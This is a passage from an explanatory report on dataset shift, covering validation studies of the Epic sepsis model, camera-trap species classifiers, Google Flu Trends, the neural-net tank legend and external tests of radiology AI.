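Let X be the image, Y the diagnosis, S the scanner, Z the model's internal representation of the image and Ŷ its prediction. The mutual information I(A; B) measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B, and it is zero if they are independent. Moyer and Golland assume that the diagnosis is independent of the scanner, and that the representation contains no information about the scanner, so I(Z; S) = 0. They conclude that

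I(Y; Ŷ) ≤ min over s of I(Y; X | S = s)

The proof has three steps:

1. The model computes Ŷ from Z, so Ŷ can't contain more information about the diagnosis than Z does.
2. If Z is the same for every scanner, it contains equally much information about the diagnosis on every scanner, including the worst.
3. On the worst scanner, the model computes Z from that scanner's images, so Z can't contain more information than they do.

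For example, suppose a model can correctly classify 95% of both ill and healthy patients using images from a sharp scanner, but only 70% using images from a blurry one. If the model has to flag the same share of ill patients on both scanners, and the same share of healthy ones, it has to discard information from the sharp images because it can't become more accurate on the blurry ones.

The second step needs a stronger condition than I(Z; S) = 0. The representation must have the same distribution on every scanner among patients with the same diagnosis, not just among all patients together. For example, suppose half the patients on each scanner are ill, and one scanner's images show the diagnosis perfectly while the other's are pure noise. A model that flags a patient whenever the image indicates illness will flag half the patients on each scanner, so its output is independent of the scanner.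 It is right about every patient on the first scanner and half of those on the second. If the two scanners see equally many patients, its overall accuracy is 75%, although the bound would allow nothing better than guessing.

DANN, one of the training methods that Yang and colleagues used on chest X-rays, is designed to meet the weaker condition, so the bound does not necessarily apply to it. CDANN takes the diagnosis into account and is designed to meet the stronger condition, so the bound applies if it succeeds.

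Moyer and Golland also consider a diagnosis that occurs at only one site. Accurate predictions of that diagnosis would reveal the site, so a model whose predictions don't depend on the site must either miss the diagnosis or wrongly assign it to patients elsewhere. In many COVID-19 datasets from 2020, for example, every positive image came from one source. Forcing a network's predictions not to depend on the source would have removed the shortcut along with the network's ability to detect the disease in those images.

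Moyer and Golland still expect the best models to lie somewhere between no constraint on scanner signals and complete invariance to them. They also suggest altering the training images artificially. The fine-tuned pathology models are consistent with this view. Their training slides showed the same tissue on five working scanners, so treating the scanners alike probably did little harm. Even so, with indices of at most 0.91, the models were not fully insensitive to the medical centre.

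## The Epic sepsis alert in United States hospitals

Most of the models in the previous sections ran only on stored images. The Epic Sepsis Model has scored patients in American hospitals since 2018, using vital signs, test results and other entries in their medical records. Researchers at the University of Michigan found that it missed two-thirds of the patients at their hospital who developed sepsis. Differences between hospitals probably explain part of this result. But the researchers also defined sepsis differently from the developer, and the model often flagged patients only after doctors had started to act.

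### The model and its alerts

Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to infection that damages the body's organs. It contributes to about one in three deaths in American hospitals, according to *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024). Patients who get antibiotics and fluids early are less likely to die, but the first symptoms are vague, and doctors often can't be sure that a patient has sepsis until later.

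Epic Systems makes medical record software that serves 54% of patients in the United States, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions* (2024). The company trained the first version of its sepsis model on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, as Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) report in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The model is a penalised logistic regression, which has the form

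log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₖxₖ

Here p is the predicted probability of sepsis. Each x is an item from the record, such as a temperature or whether a doctor has ordered a certain drug, and each β is that item's weight. Training fits the weights to the data, with a penalty on large weights to limit overfitting.

The software recalculates each patient's score every 15 or 20 minutes, on a scale from 0 to 100. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said in Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike in sepsis alerts* that the score is meant to be the percentage chance of sepsis in the next six hours. Epic suggested sending an alert at a score between 5 and 8, and Michigan chose 6. Two hospitals in Houston used the same threshold. There, a warning appeared on the screen when a doctor or nurse opened the patient's chart (Ostermayer, Braunheim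 and colleagues, 2024, *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*).

### The Michigan validation

The Michigan team studied 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. The hospital calculated scores for all these patients but sent live alerts on only two units, so the alerts could have had little effect on the results.

Sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospitalisations (7%). Wong and colleagues found an AUC of 0.63 (95% confidence interval 0.62–0.64), compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At the threshold of 6, the published figures imply the following counts:

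| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases while flagging 18% of all hospitalisations. About one in eight of the flagged patients had sepsis.

Some of those patients were already getting treatment. An alert was most likely to help patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, and the model flagged 183 of them. Staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients for each of these 183.

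### Different definitions of sepsis

Epic's developers had identified sepsis from billing records and set its onset at the time a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Singh objected to both choices in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. He said that hospitals bill differently and that a model trained this way learns to predict sepsis that clinicians have recognised, at the time they recognise it. His team instead defined sepsis by combining the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) with a rule based on diagnosis codes, signs of inflammation and organ damage.

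This is concept shift, because the same patient could count as having sepsis under one definition but not the other. Singh thought the two sides had measured different things, and that what Epic measured was less useful to hospitals and patients. He did not claim that Epic had made a mistake in its analysis.

One hospital's results are consistent with this explanation. Cull and colleagues (2023) used diagnosis codes to identify sepsis and found an AUC of 0.83 for the first version of the model, as good as Epic's own figures. But the hospital's patients also differed from Michigan's.

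A more direct test is to score one set of predictions against several definitions of sepsis. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) did this in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, using a later version of Epic's model. The model ran silently (clinicians could not see its scores) during 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts.

| Definition | Main use | Encounters with sepsis | AUC |
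|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | Medicare's reporting on hospital quality | 1.2% | 0.94 |
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 2.9% | 0.89 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | CDC surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 |

The AUC varied by 0.09 although the hospitals, patients and predictions were the same. Epic's figures for the first version were 0.13 to 0.20 higher than Michigan's. The definition could therefore explain much of that gap, but this experiment does not measure how much, because it used a different model and definitions that don't exactly match those in the earlier dispute.

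### Alerts that followed the doctors

The first version also used antibiotic orders as predictors. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so the order helps predict a sepsis diagnosis but gives the doctor no new information. If an antibiotic order had a weight of 1.1 in the formula above, it would triple the predicted odds of sepsis and raise a patient's score from 3 to about 8.5, well over Michigan's threshold, even if the patient's condition had not changed.

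Kamran and colleagues call this label leakage. To measure it, they calculated the model's accuracy at three points during 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan between 2018 and 2020, 3,766 of which involved sepsis. For each point, they used the highest score the patient had reached by then.

| Predictions included | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
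| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Signs of treatment included orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures and lactate, a blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria. When predictions made after these orders were excluded, the model ranked patients no better than chance.

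Antibiotic orders were probably not the only clue to what doctors suspected. The AUC was 0.55 for predictions made before any antibiotics or fluids, but 0.49 for those made before any lactate test or blood culture. Earlier predictions are also based on less information, which would make the task harder for any model.

The AUC of 0.87 for all predictions is at least as high as Epic's own figures, even though Michigan had supplied none of the training data. The model could still recognise sepsis at the new hospital once doctors had responded to the illness. An external test can miss this shortcut, as it can with chest drains, because doctors everywhere order antibiotics for suspected sepsis. To expose it, researchers have to exclude the predictions that came too late to be useful.

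### Differences between hospitals

Definitions and leakage are not the whole explanation, because the model's performance also varied between hospitals that used the same definition and timing. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested both versions at four health systems, using Sepsis-3 throughout. The AUC of the first version ranged from 0.65 to 0.84.

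An earlier study examined the reasons using more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals between January 2020 and June 2022. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model performed worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more patients with cancer. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick people. A patient having chemotherapy, for example, may have abnormal blood counts unrelated to infection.

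AUC also falls when patients are more alike, so the lower AUCs don't prove that the model was invalid at these hospitals. Nine hospitals are also too few to separate the effects of cancer, other illnesses and sepsis rates, which tend to be correlated.

Ostermayer and colleagues examined 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in Houston in 2023, when the first version of Epic's model was issuing alerts. Only 550 of the 5,433 patients with sepsis (10%) developed it within six hours after an alert. The study gives a sensitivity of 14.7%, but that calculation leaves out patients with sepsis whose alert came at another time. The median warning time was zero minutes.

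The researchers attribute part of this result to differences between their mostly Hispanic and Black patients and the patients whose data Epic used to build the model, but they had no comparison group to test this. They also defined sepsis differently from Epic. In addition, an alert that appears only when someone opens a chart may come late even if the score rose in time.

### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the 2021 Michigan study, as Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company argued that the researchers had not accounted for the tuning that hospitals do before using the model.

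Tuning can mean choosing a different threshold. A lower threshold would have caught more of the 1,709 missed cases but produced more false alerts. Michigan's threshold was already within the range Epic recommended, and changing it could not have raised the AUC above 0.63. Refitting the model's weights to local patients could have raised the AUC, and Epic made this possible in the second version.

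Some hospitals had reported success with the tool, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. The main published evidence of benefit to patients comes from Cull and colleagues, who found that the odds of dying in hospital with sepsis fell by 44% after their hospital introduced the alert. Dutta and colleagues consider this study highly prone to bias. It relied on billing codes, and a hospital looking harder for sepsis will diagnose more mild cases, which lowers the death rate among diagnosed patients even if no more patients survive.

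### The surge in alerts in spring 2020

In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient arrived, Michigan paused the alerts because nurses said there were too many. A 2021 letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine* linked the pause to dataset shift.

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, checked whether the number of alerts had really risen. They collected scores from 24 hospitals in four health systems, including Michigan, and aligned them by the date of each system's first COVID-19 case. They applied a threshold of 6 and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

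| | Three weeks before | Three weeks after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 | −35% |
| Patients alerted per day | 953 | 1,363 | +43% |
| Share of patients alerted | 9% | 21% | |

The nurses were right that alerts had increased. The share of patients who triggered an alert rose at most of the larger hospitals and varied more at the smaller ones. Two weeks later, the overall share had reached 23%.

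These figures do not show that the model had become less accurate, because the researchers did not check which of the alerted patients had sepsis. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. Even a perfectly accurate model would have flagged a larger share of them.

A rough calculation suggests that cancellations can explain only part of the rise. If they had removed only patients without alerts, and nothing else had changed, the original 953 alerts would have been 14% of the smaller total. The rest of the rise, to 21%, must have come from new patients or from higher scores among those who stayed. Many of the new patients had COVID-19, and more than a quarter of those hospitalised with it in the first wave needed transfer to intensive care or died. Severe COVID-19 can itself cause sepsis, so some of the extra alerts may have been correct.

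Pausing the alerts could still have been sensible. The researchers point out that hospitals had designed their responses to sepsis alerts mainly for bacterial infections, and a correct alert about a viral infection may not call for the same treatment. Accurate alerts can also overwhelm a short-staffed hospital.

### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds the outputs of many small decision trees and trains each tree to reduce the errors left by those before it. The effect of one measurement can therefore depend on others, whereas a logistic regression like the one above adds their effects. Epic also trained the new version on the Sepsis-3 definition and let hospitals fine-tune it on their own records. By August 2025, Epic said 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still had the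 first version.

Wong, Currey and colleagues studied 227,091 encounters that took place after the four health systems introduced the new version, which all four had fine-tuned. To make the sites comparable, they set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon Health & Science University | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
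| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before sepsis, hours | 7.3 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version performed better than the old one at every site and on every measure, and it relied less on doctors having acted first. When the researchers counted only scores recorded before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or cultures, the AUC was still between 0.80 and 0.90. Dutta and colleagues found no drop in AUC on Sepsis-3 when they excluded scores recorded after orders for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics. However, excluding scores recorded after the first lactate order lowered the AUC from 0.89 to 0.75.

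Even after fine-tuning, the same score meant different things at different hospitals. Using Emory's threshold of 37 at Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of the cases there, perhaps far fewer. Relying on a single default is also risky. Epic recommended 25 for initial evaluations, which is higher than Michigan needed and lower than the other three sites needed. The researchers advise each hospital to test the model on its own patients.

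The sensitivity of 60% also overstates how many patients the model could help. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if the patient has not yet had a complete blood count, so the study left out people who developed sepsis during that time. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. If they are counted as missed, the sensitivity there falls to 42% (0.60 × 0.70).

Because alerts were live during the study, they may have influenced its results. An alert can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the Sepsis-3 definition, so a false alert could help make itself appear correct in the record. The researchers think this effect was small because sepsis rates did not change significantly after the new version arrived, and all four sites had already been using alerts from the old one.

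The study can't separate the effect of the new design from that of fine-tuning, because every site adjusted the new version. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran the unadjusted new version silently on 31,951 hospitalisations at three hospitals around Boston, and reported an AUC of 0.86 in the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. This suggests that much of the improvement did not depend on local training.

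### Scoring patients or predictions

The AUC on the same Boston data was only 0.62 when Tuttle and colleagues scored each prediction instead of each patient. A patient in hospital for three days gets nearly 300 predictions, and researchers have to decide how to turn them into one measure of accuracy.

In the patient-level analysis, each hospitalisation counted once. For patients with sepsis, the researchers used the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began. For everyone else, they used the highest score from their entire stay.

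The prediction-level analysis ran the same test every hour, starting two hours after admission. Each test took every patient's highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. The overall result was an average of the AUCs for each hour of the stay, with more weight given to hours with more patients.

The patient-level method can raise the AUC in two ways. It does not count false alerts that patients with sepsis had more than eight hours before the sepsis began. It also gives most patients without sepsis little time to trigger a false alert, because their median stay was 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis.

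The comparison between patients changes too. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 people go home from the emergency department after a few hours, all with low scores. The other 100 stay in hospital with higher scores. Ten of them develop sepsis the next day, and the model has no idea which ten. At the patient level, each person with sepsis ranks above the 900 who went home and ties with the 90 others who stayed, so

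AUC = (900 + ½ × 90) / 990 ≈ 0.95

By the next morning, only the 100 admitted patients are left, and the AUC among them is 0.5. The model has identified who is ill enough to stay in hospital, which the staff already know. Dutta and colleagues found a smaller drop in real data. The AUC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89 across all encounters, most of which ended with the patient going home from the emergency department, but 0.75 among patients admitted from there.

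Other studies found a smaller drop when they scored predictions. The AUC for sepsis within 12 hours ranged from 0.75 to 0.85 across the four health systems, and the AUC for sepsis within eight hours was 0.84 at Mass General Brigham. Those hospitals had adapted the model to their own patients. Their analyses also appear to have pooled predictions from different hours, which can raise the AUC if the model separates newly arrived patients from those later in their stay.

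Patient-level scoring can also lower a model's measured performance. In the Michigan data that Kamran and colleagues used, patients with sepsis met the criteria after a median of five hours, while those without sepsis stayed for a median of 86 hours. Many patients without sepsis had far more time to reach a high score, which may be one reason the AUC before treatment fell below 0.5. Differences in length of stay may also exaggerate the variation between the four health systems. Emory and MetroHealth had the highest AUCs and median stays of about five hours, compared with about a day at the other two. But the prediction-level AUCs also varied, so length of stay can't fully explain the variation.

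Patient-level results are a reasonable guide if a high score puts a patient on a watch list for the rest of the stay, but prediction-level results are closer to the experience of a nurse who has to respond to each alert. In Boston, 14.5% of flagged patients developed sepsis, but only about 4% of high scores came in the eight hours before sepsis developed, or roughly 24 false alerts for every correct one.

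Hospitals can mute repeat alerts to reduce this burden, and Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend doing so. When they simulated an eight-hour pause after each alert, the number of alerts fell substantially, though most of those left were still false. Tuttle and colleagues found that the same rule lowered the prediction-level AUC from 0.62 to 0.53. They suggest that an early false alert can silence a later alert that would have come just before the patient developed sepsis.

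### Duke's Sepsis Watch

Duke University's health system developed its own sepsis model, Sepsis Watch. The model continued to perform well when Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested it at several sites in a community health system. This counts against the idea that sepsis varies too much between hospitals for a model to transfer.

Wong, Currey and colleagues note that published AUCs for Sepsis Watch and some other recent models are generally higher than those they found for Epic's second version. This does not establish that Sepsis Watch is better, because changing the definition of sepsis moved the AUC by 0.09 in the Mass General Brigham results, and changing the scoring method moved it by 0.24 in the Boston results. A fair comparison would require running both models on the same patients, with the same definition of sepsis and the same rule for which predictions count.

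## Failures outside medicine

Neural networks that identify wild animals make about twice as many errors on pictures from a new camera as on pictures from the cameras used in training. Google's system for estimating flu from web searches missed the start of the 2009 pandemic and later overestimated flu for two years, though dataset shift explains only part of that failure. The story of an army tank detector that learned to recognise the weather is probably untrue, although it is the best-known example of dataset shift.

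### Wildlife cameras

Ecologists monitor animals with camera traps, fixed cameras triggered by heat or movement. A study may use hundreds of cameras, and sorting the pictures by hand is slow, so ecologists would like to train a classifier on pictures from a few cameras and use it on the rest. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) tests how well this works.

"Recognition in Terra Incognita" used 57,868 images from 20 cameras in the American Southwest, which biologists had sorted into 15 kinds of animal. The researchers trained a network on images from ten cameras, then tested it on images from the same cameras on other days and on images from nine new cameras. They alternated training and test days because splitting the images at a single date would have added a second shift, as vegetation and wildlife change with the seasons. The cameras take bursts of up to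 five frames, so the researchers also counted how often the network got at least one frame in a burst right.

| Share of animals misidentified | Known cameras | New cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Image cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |
| Cropped, at least one frame in the burst correct | 5.5% | 12.1% |

Dataset shift explains this failure. When the camera changed, the error rate on single frames more than doubled, even though the region, species and labelling method stayed the same.

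The reason the camera mattered is less clear. Cropping removes most of the background, and it cut the increase in errors from 22 percentage points to 11. But cropping also makes the animal larger in the network's input, which helped at known cameras too, so removing the background may not account for all of the improvement. The remaining 11 points could come from the scenery still visible around the animal, or from differences in distance, camera angle and lighting, since some cameras lit the animals with infrared at night and others with a white flash.

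Beery and colleagues thought prevalence shift was an unlikely cause because the overall mix of species was similar at known and new cameras. However, the mix varied widely between individual cameras, and a network could exploit this. If one camera photographs nine coyotes for every bobcat and another photographs the reverse, a network that recognises the background and guesses the usual animal will be right 90% of the time at these two cameras. It will do no better than chance at new cameras, even if coyotes and bobcats are equally common overall at both known and new cameras. The pneumonia networks could take the same shortcut by recognising the hospital. The researchers did not measure how much this shortcut contributed.

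Training on more images from the same cameras improved accuracy at new cameras only slightly. Accuracy on cropped animals at new cameras was 80.6% with a quarter of the available training images, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them. Increasing the number of training cameras from two to ten also made little difference, though the researchers expected the gap between familiar and new cameras to narrow with many more. A version of DANN, the training method that hides an image's source from the network, did not help.

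Finding an animal in a picture transferred better to new cameras than identifying it. The researchers trained separate networks to draw a box around each animal and scored them by mean average precision, which rewards finding more of the animals with fewer false detections. The score was about 77% at known cameras and 71% at new ones. Using the most confident detection in each burst raised the scores to about 85% at known cameras and 84% at new ones.

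Beery, Morris and Yang (2019) build on this difference in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*. They propose using one general detector everywhere to find the animals, then training a species classifier on a small set of labelled images from the new region. They warn that accuracy can collapse in a new region, where some of the species are new. *WildIng* (2026) studies this kind of change in region, using the images from the American Southwest and others from the Serengeti.

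### Scores on iWildCam

The WILDS benchmarks include iWildCam, a larger test of the same problem with 182 species. According to *Accuracy on the Line*, the training set has 129,809 images from 243 cameras. One test set has 8,154 images from the same cameras, and the other has 42,791 images from 48 new cameras.

The usual measure is macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the K species in the test set:

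macro F1 = (1/K) Σ F1ₖ

*WILDS* uses a measure that gives rare and common species equal weight, because rare and endangered species are the most important to monitor accurately.

Wizwand's *SOTA Wildlife Species Classification benchmarks and papers with code*, a page that compiles published results, lists a best score of 59.9 at known cameras. Wizwand's *Multiclass Classification on iWildCam WILDS 2.0 (OOD)*, whose results run to August 2023, lists a best score of 46 at new cameras. Both scores come from a fine-tuning method called FLYP, which still does worse at new cameras despite training on more than 200 cameras.

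The choice of network seems to have mattered more than special training methods. On images from new cameras, ordinary training scored 33.3 in one team's experiment and 41.4 with a large vision transformer. A combination that included CORAL, a method for making a network work equally well across groups, scored 34.6. These results come from different papers, so other differences between the experiments may have contributed.

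Small differences in these scores mean little because many species have ten or fewer test images. If a species had only one image in a test with all 182 species, classifying that image correctly could raise the overall score by more than half a point. *Improving Baselines in the Wild* also reports that validation scores on iWildCam are only weakly correlated with test scores. The model with the best validation score may therefore not be the best one for new cameras.

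### Google Flu Trends

Google launched Flu Trends in November 2008 to estimate flu activity in the United States from web searches. The CDC already published the share of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness, but with a delay of one to two weeks. Google's estimates were ready in about a day, and other researchers used them in their own flu forecasts.

The developers took the 50 million most common searches and looked for those whose weekly frequency best matched the CDC's figures from 2003 to 2007. They kept 45. If q is the share of all searches that used one of these terms, and p is the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness, the model was

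log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁ log(q / (1 − q))

*Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011) reports that the Google Flu Trends model did about as well on a flu season its developers had held back as it did on the others. But every season in the data was an ordinary winter one, so this was like an internal test at a single hospital.

*The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) criticises how Google chose the search terms. With 50 million candidate terms and only 1,152 data points to match, many terms would fit the flu data by chance or because people also searched for them more in winter. The developers had to remove searches about high school basketball by hand. The model was thus using winter as a shortcut for predicting flu, and this failed when a new strain, H1N1, arrived in the spring of 2009.

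*Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) compared Google's estimates with the CDC's figures. The last column below compares the two totals for flu-like illness above the normal seasonal level.

| | Peak share of visits, CDC | Peak share of visits, Google | Google's total excess as a share of the CDC's |
|---|---|---|---|
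| Spring 2009 (original model) | 2.7% | 1.5% | 3% |
| Autumn 2009 (updated model) | 7.7% | 7.1% | 74% |
| 2012–13 season (updated model) | 6.1% | 10.6% | 268% |

Google's original flu model missed the spring wave almost entirely. In New York City, flu-like illness reached 14.3% of emergency department visits, while the model's estimate for New York State peaked at 1.4%. This underestimate was plainly an error, whereas the surge in sepsis alerts in 2020 may have been partly correct.

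### Why the model missed the 2009 wave

Cook and colleagues at Google and the CDC traced much of the error to the choice of search terms. Searches about complications of flu, such as bronchitis and pneumonia, made up 48% of the original model's search volume, while searches about flu symptoms made up only 8%. During the pandemic, people searched for complications less often than expected from the CDC's figures, but searches for "symptoms of flu" continued to match those figures.

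This was concept shift, because the same volume of searches now corresponded to more flu. A change in the amount of flu would not have caused this error if people had kept searching in the same way.

The researchers could not determine exactly why searches had changed. People may use different terms when they fall ill in warm weather. The CDC's figures may also have shifted, because people with mild symptoms seem to have gone to the doctor more readily in the first weeks of the pandemic. That would have raised the share of visits for flu-like illness even if infections had not risen.

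Google introduced an updated model in September 2009 that used about 160 search terms, and most of the search volume came from searches about symptoms. Its estimates for the first wave had a correlation of 0.95 with the CDC's figures, compared with 0.29 for the original model, but this is a weak test because Google had used data from that wave to build the update. The correlation of 0.985 for the second wave is better evidence because most of that wave came after the training data ended.

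### Why the updated model overestimated flu

In the 2012–13 season, the updated model's peak was far too high and three weeks late, yet Olson and colleagues found that its estimates explained 90% of the weekly variation in the CDC's figures (R² = 0.90). Correlation measures whether two series rise and fall together, so estimates that were exactly double the true figure every week would be perfectly correlated with it. A high correlation does not show that the estimates are at the right level, just as a high AUC does not show that a model is well calibrated.

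Google's flu estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. A common explanation is that alarming news stories led healthy people to search for flu. *Social media*, an article on outbreak surveillance, gives this reason and adds that the model could not distinguish flu from illnesses with similar symptoms. Lazer and colleagues accept that news coverage may have played a part in 2012–13. But one winter of alarming news can't explain so many weeks of high estimates.

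"The Parable of Google Flu" suggests that changes to Google's search engine are a likely cause of Google Flu Trends' overestimates. Google reported in June 2011 that it had begun suggesting related searches, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever or cough. Both features could increase flu-related searches even if flu cases didn't rise, just as a software upgrade on British mammography machines raised an AI system's scores with no increase in cancer.

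The evidence for this explanation is circumstantial. Searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, correlated closely with the errors in Google's estimates. But Google never published its full list of search terms, so Lazer and colleagues could not check whether the model used the searches that the new features encouraged.

Whatever caused the shift, Google could have corrected for much of it, because it could compare its estimates with the CDC's figures within two weeks. Cook and colleagues had described annual updates, but according to Lazer and colleagues, the 2009 model ran with few changes until October 2013.

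Lazer and colleagues also tested simple alternatives. A forecast based only on the CDC's earlier figures had an average error 36% lower than that of Flu Trends. Combining those figures with Google's estimates, and correcting for Google's recent errors, made the average error 52% lower than that of Flu Trends. The searches therefore still contained useful information about flu, and Flu Trends failed partly because it was not maintained well enough. *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation* reports that Google recalibrated the model for the 2013–14 season. Google stopped publishing estimates in 2015.

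### The tank detector that learned the weather

In the usual version of this story, the US Army trains a neural network to distinguish photographs of tanks hidden among trees from photographs of trees alone. The network classifies a held-back set of photographs perfectly but does no better than chance on a new set. Someone then notices that the network had learned to recognise the weather, because all the original tank photographs were taken on cloudy days and all the others on sunny days.

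The mechanism is sound, and many COVID-19 datasets had the same flaw. But there is no good evidence that the episode took place.

In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, the writer Gwern collected dozens of retellings of the tank story and found no original source. The retellings are set in the 1960s, the 1980s or the Gulf War. The tanks are American, Soviet or plywood, and the two sets of photographs differ in clouds, shadows or how the film was developed. In some versions, the tank photographs are the ones taken on sunny days. One of the earliest printed versions is a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, who call the story a legend. Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI research, left out that word when he repeated the story in a book the same year. The blogger jefftk also looked for the origin in *Detecting Tanks* and ruled out one widely used dataset because the story was already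 in print by 1992.

The Army did pay for research on detecting tanks. In the early 1960s, Laveen Kanal and his colleagues at Philco-Ford built a layered classifier to find them in aerial photographs. Kanal later recalled that it worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. A 1962 report from the project describes a processing step that removes differences in overall brightness, which would have made it hard for the classifier to rely on the weather.

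The computer scientist Edward Fredkin described a possible origin for the story in a 2013 email. About half a century earlier, he had heard a talk in Los Angeles about a network that detected tanks, and afterwards he suggested that it had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Gwern thinks the talk was probably about Kanal's project, and that people who retold the story turned Fredkin's objection into a finding. This is plausible, but Fredkin did not identify the speaker. There may still have been a real failure that was forgotten, especially since the Army classified some of the reports, but the search gives good reason not to cite the story as fact.

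At least one medical article, *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (Challen, Denny and colleagues, 2019), presents the tank story as an early Army experiment and uses it to introduce distribution shift. The same article also gives a documented example, a system for reading retinal scans that worked on images from one machine but not from another until its developers added a step to adjust for the difference. The AI Incident Database's *Report 422* reproduces Gwern's article under an incident entry for the tank story.

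In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a flawed network that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. They wanted to see whether people would notice the problem when shown an explanation of its predictions. Some retellings leave out that the flaw was deliberate.

Gwern also collected accounts of accidental cases. Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher, described a project in which students photographed 54 kinds of insect in alcohol, one kind at a time. The bubbles in the alcohol differed from day to day, and the classifier learned to recognise them. The team discovered this from a saliency map. In a competition to identify fish on fishing boats, models could predict the kind of fish from the boat.

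Gwern argues that dataset bias is real but that the tank story exaggerates it. Modern image networks usually start from ImageNet training, developers vary the brightness and colour of the training images, and heatmaps can reveal odd behaviour. These precautions make a pure brightness detector unlikely, but they are less effective against other kinds of shift. The wildlife network's error rate doubled at new cameras, even though it had started from ImageNet and its developers had randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured the training images.

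Gwern's other argument is that networks usually lose only part of their accuracy on new data. In a 2011 study by Torralba and Efros, for example, the accuracy of a car classifier fell from 57% to 36% on a different dataset. Most documented cases are partial failures like this, but these can be harder to notice than total failures. The Army would quickly have found out that its tank detector was guessing, whereas an ecologist could use a classifier that is right about 80% of the time without realising that it had been right 92% of the time at the original cameras.

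## How often accuracy drops at a new site, and why ordinary tests miss it

Most radiology algorithms are less accurate on images from a new source than on their developers' own test images. In the main review of the subject, about a quarter were much less accurate. A good internal score is little help in predicting this, because models with the same internal score can perform differently at a new hospital, and a model with a good average score can still fail for a group of patients.

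### Reviews of external tests

Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022), in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, reviewed 83 studies from January 2015 to April 2021 that had tested deep learning algorithms on external data. The studies covered 86 algorithms, and 70 of them (81%) did at least slightly worse on the external data. AuntMinnie's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?*, a news report on the review, gives the full distribution:

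| Change in AUC on external data | Algorithms |
|---|---|
| Fell by 0.10 or more | 21 (24%) |
| Fell by 0.05 to 0.10 | 21 (24%) |
| Changed by less than 0.05 | 40 (47%) |
| Rose by 0.05 to 0.10 | 3 (3%) |
| Rose by 0.10 or more | 1 (1%) |

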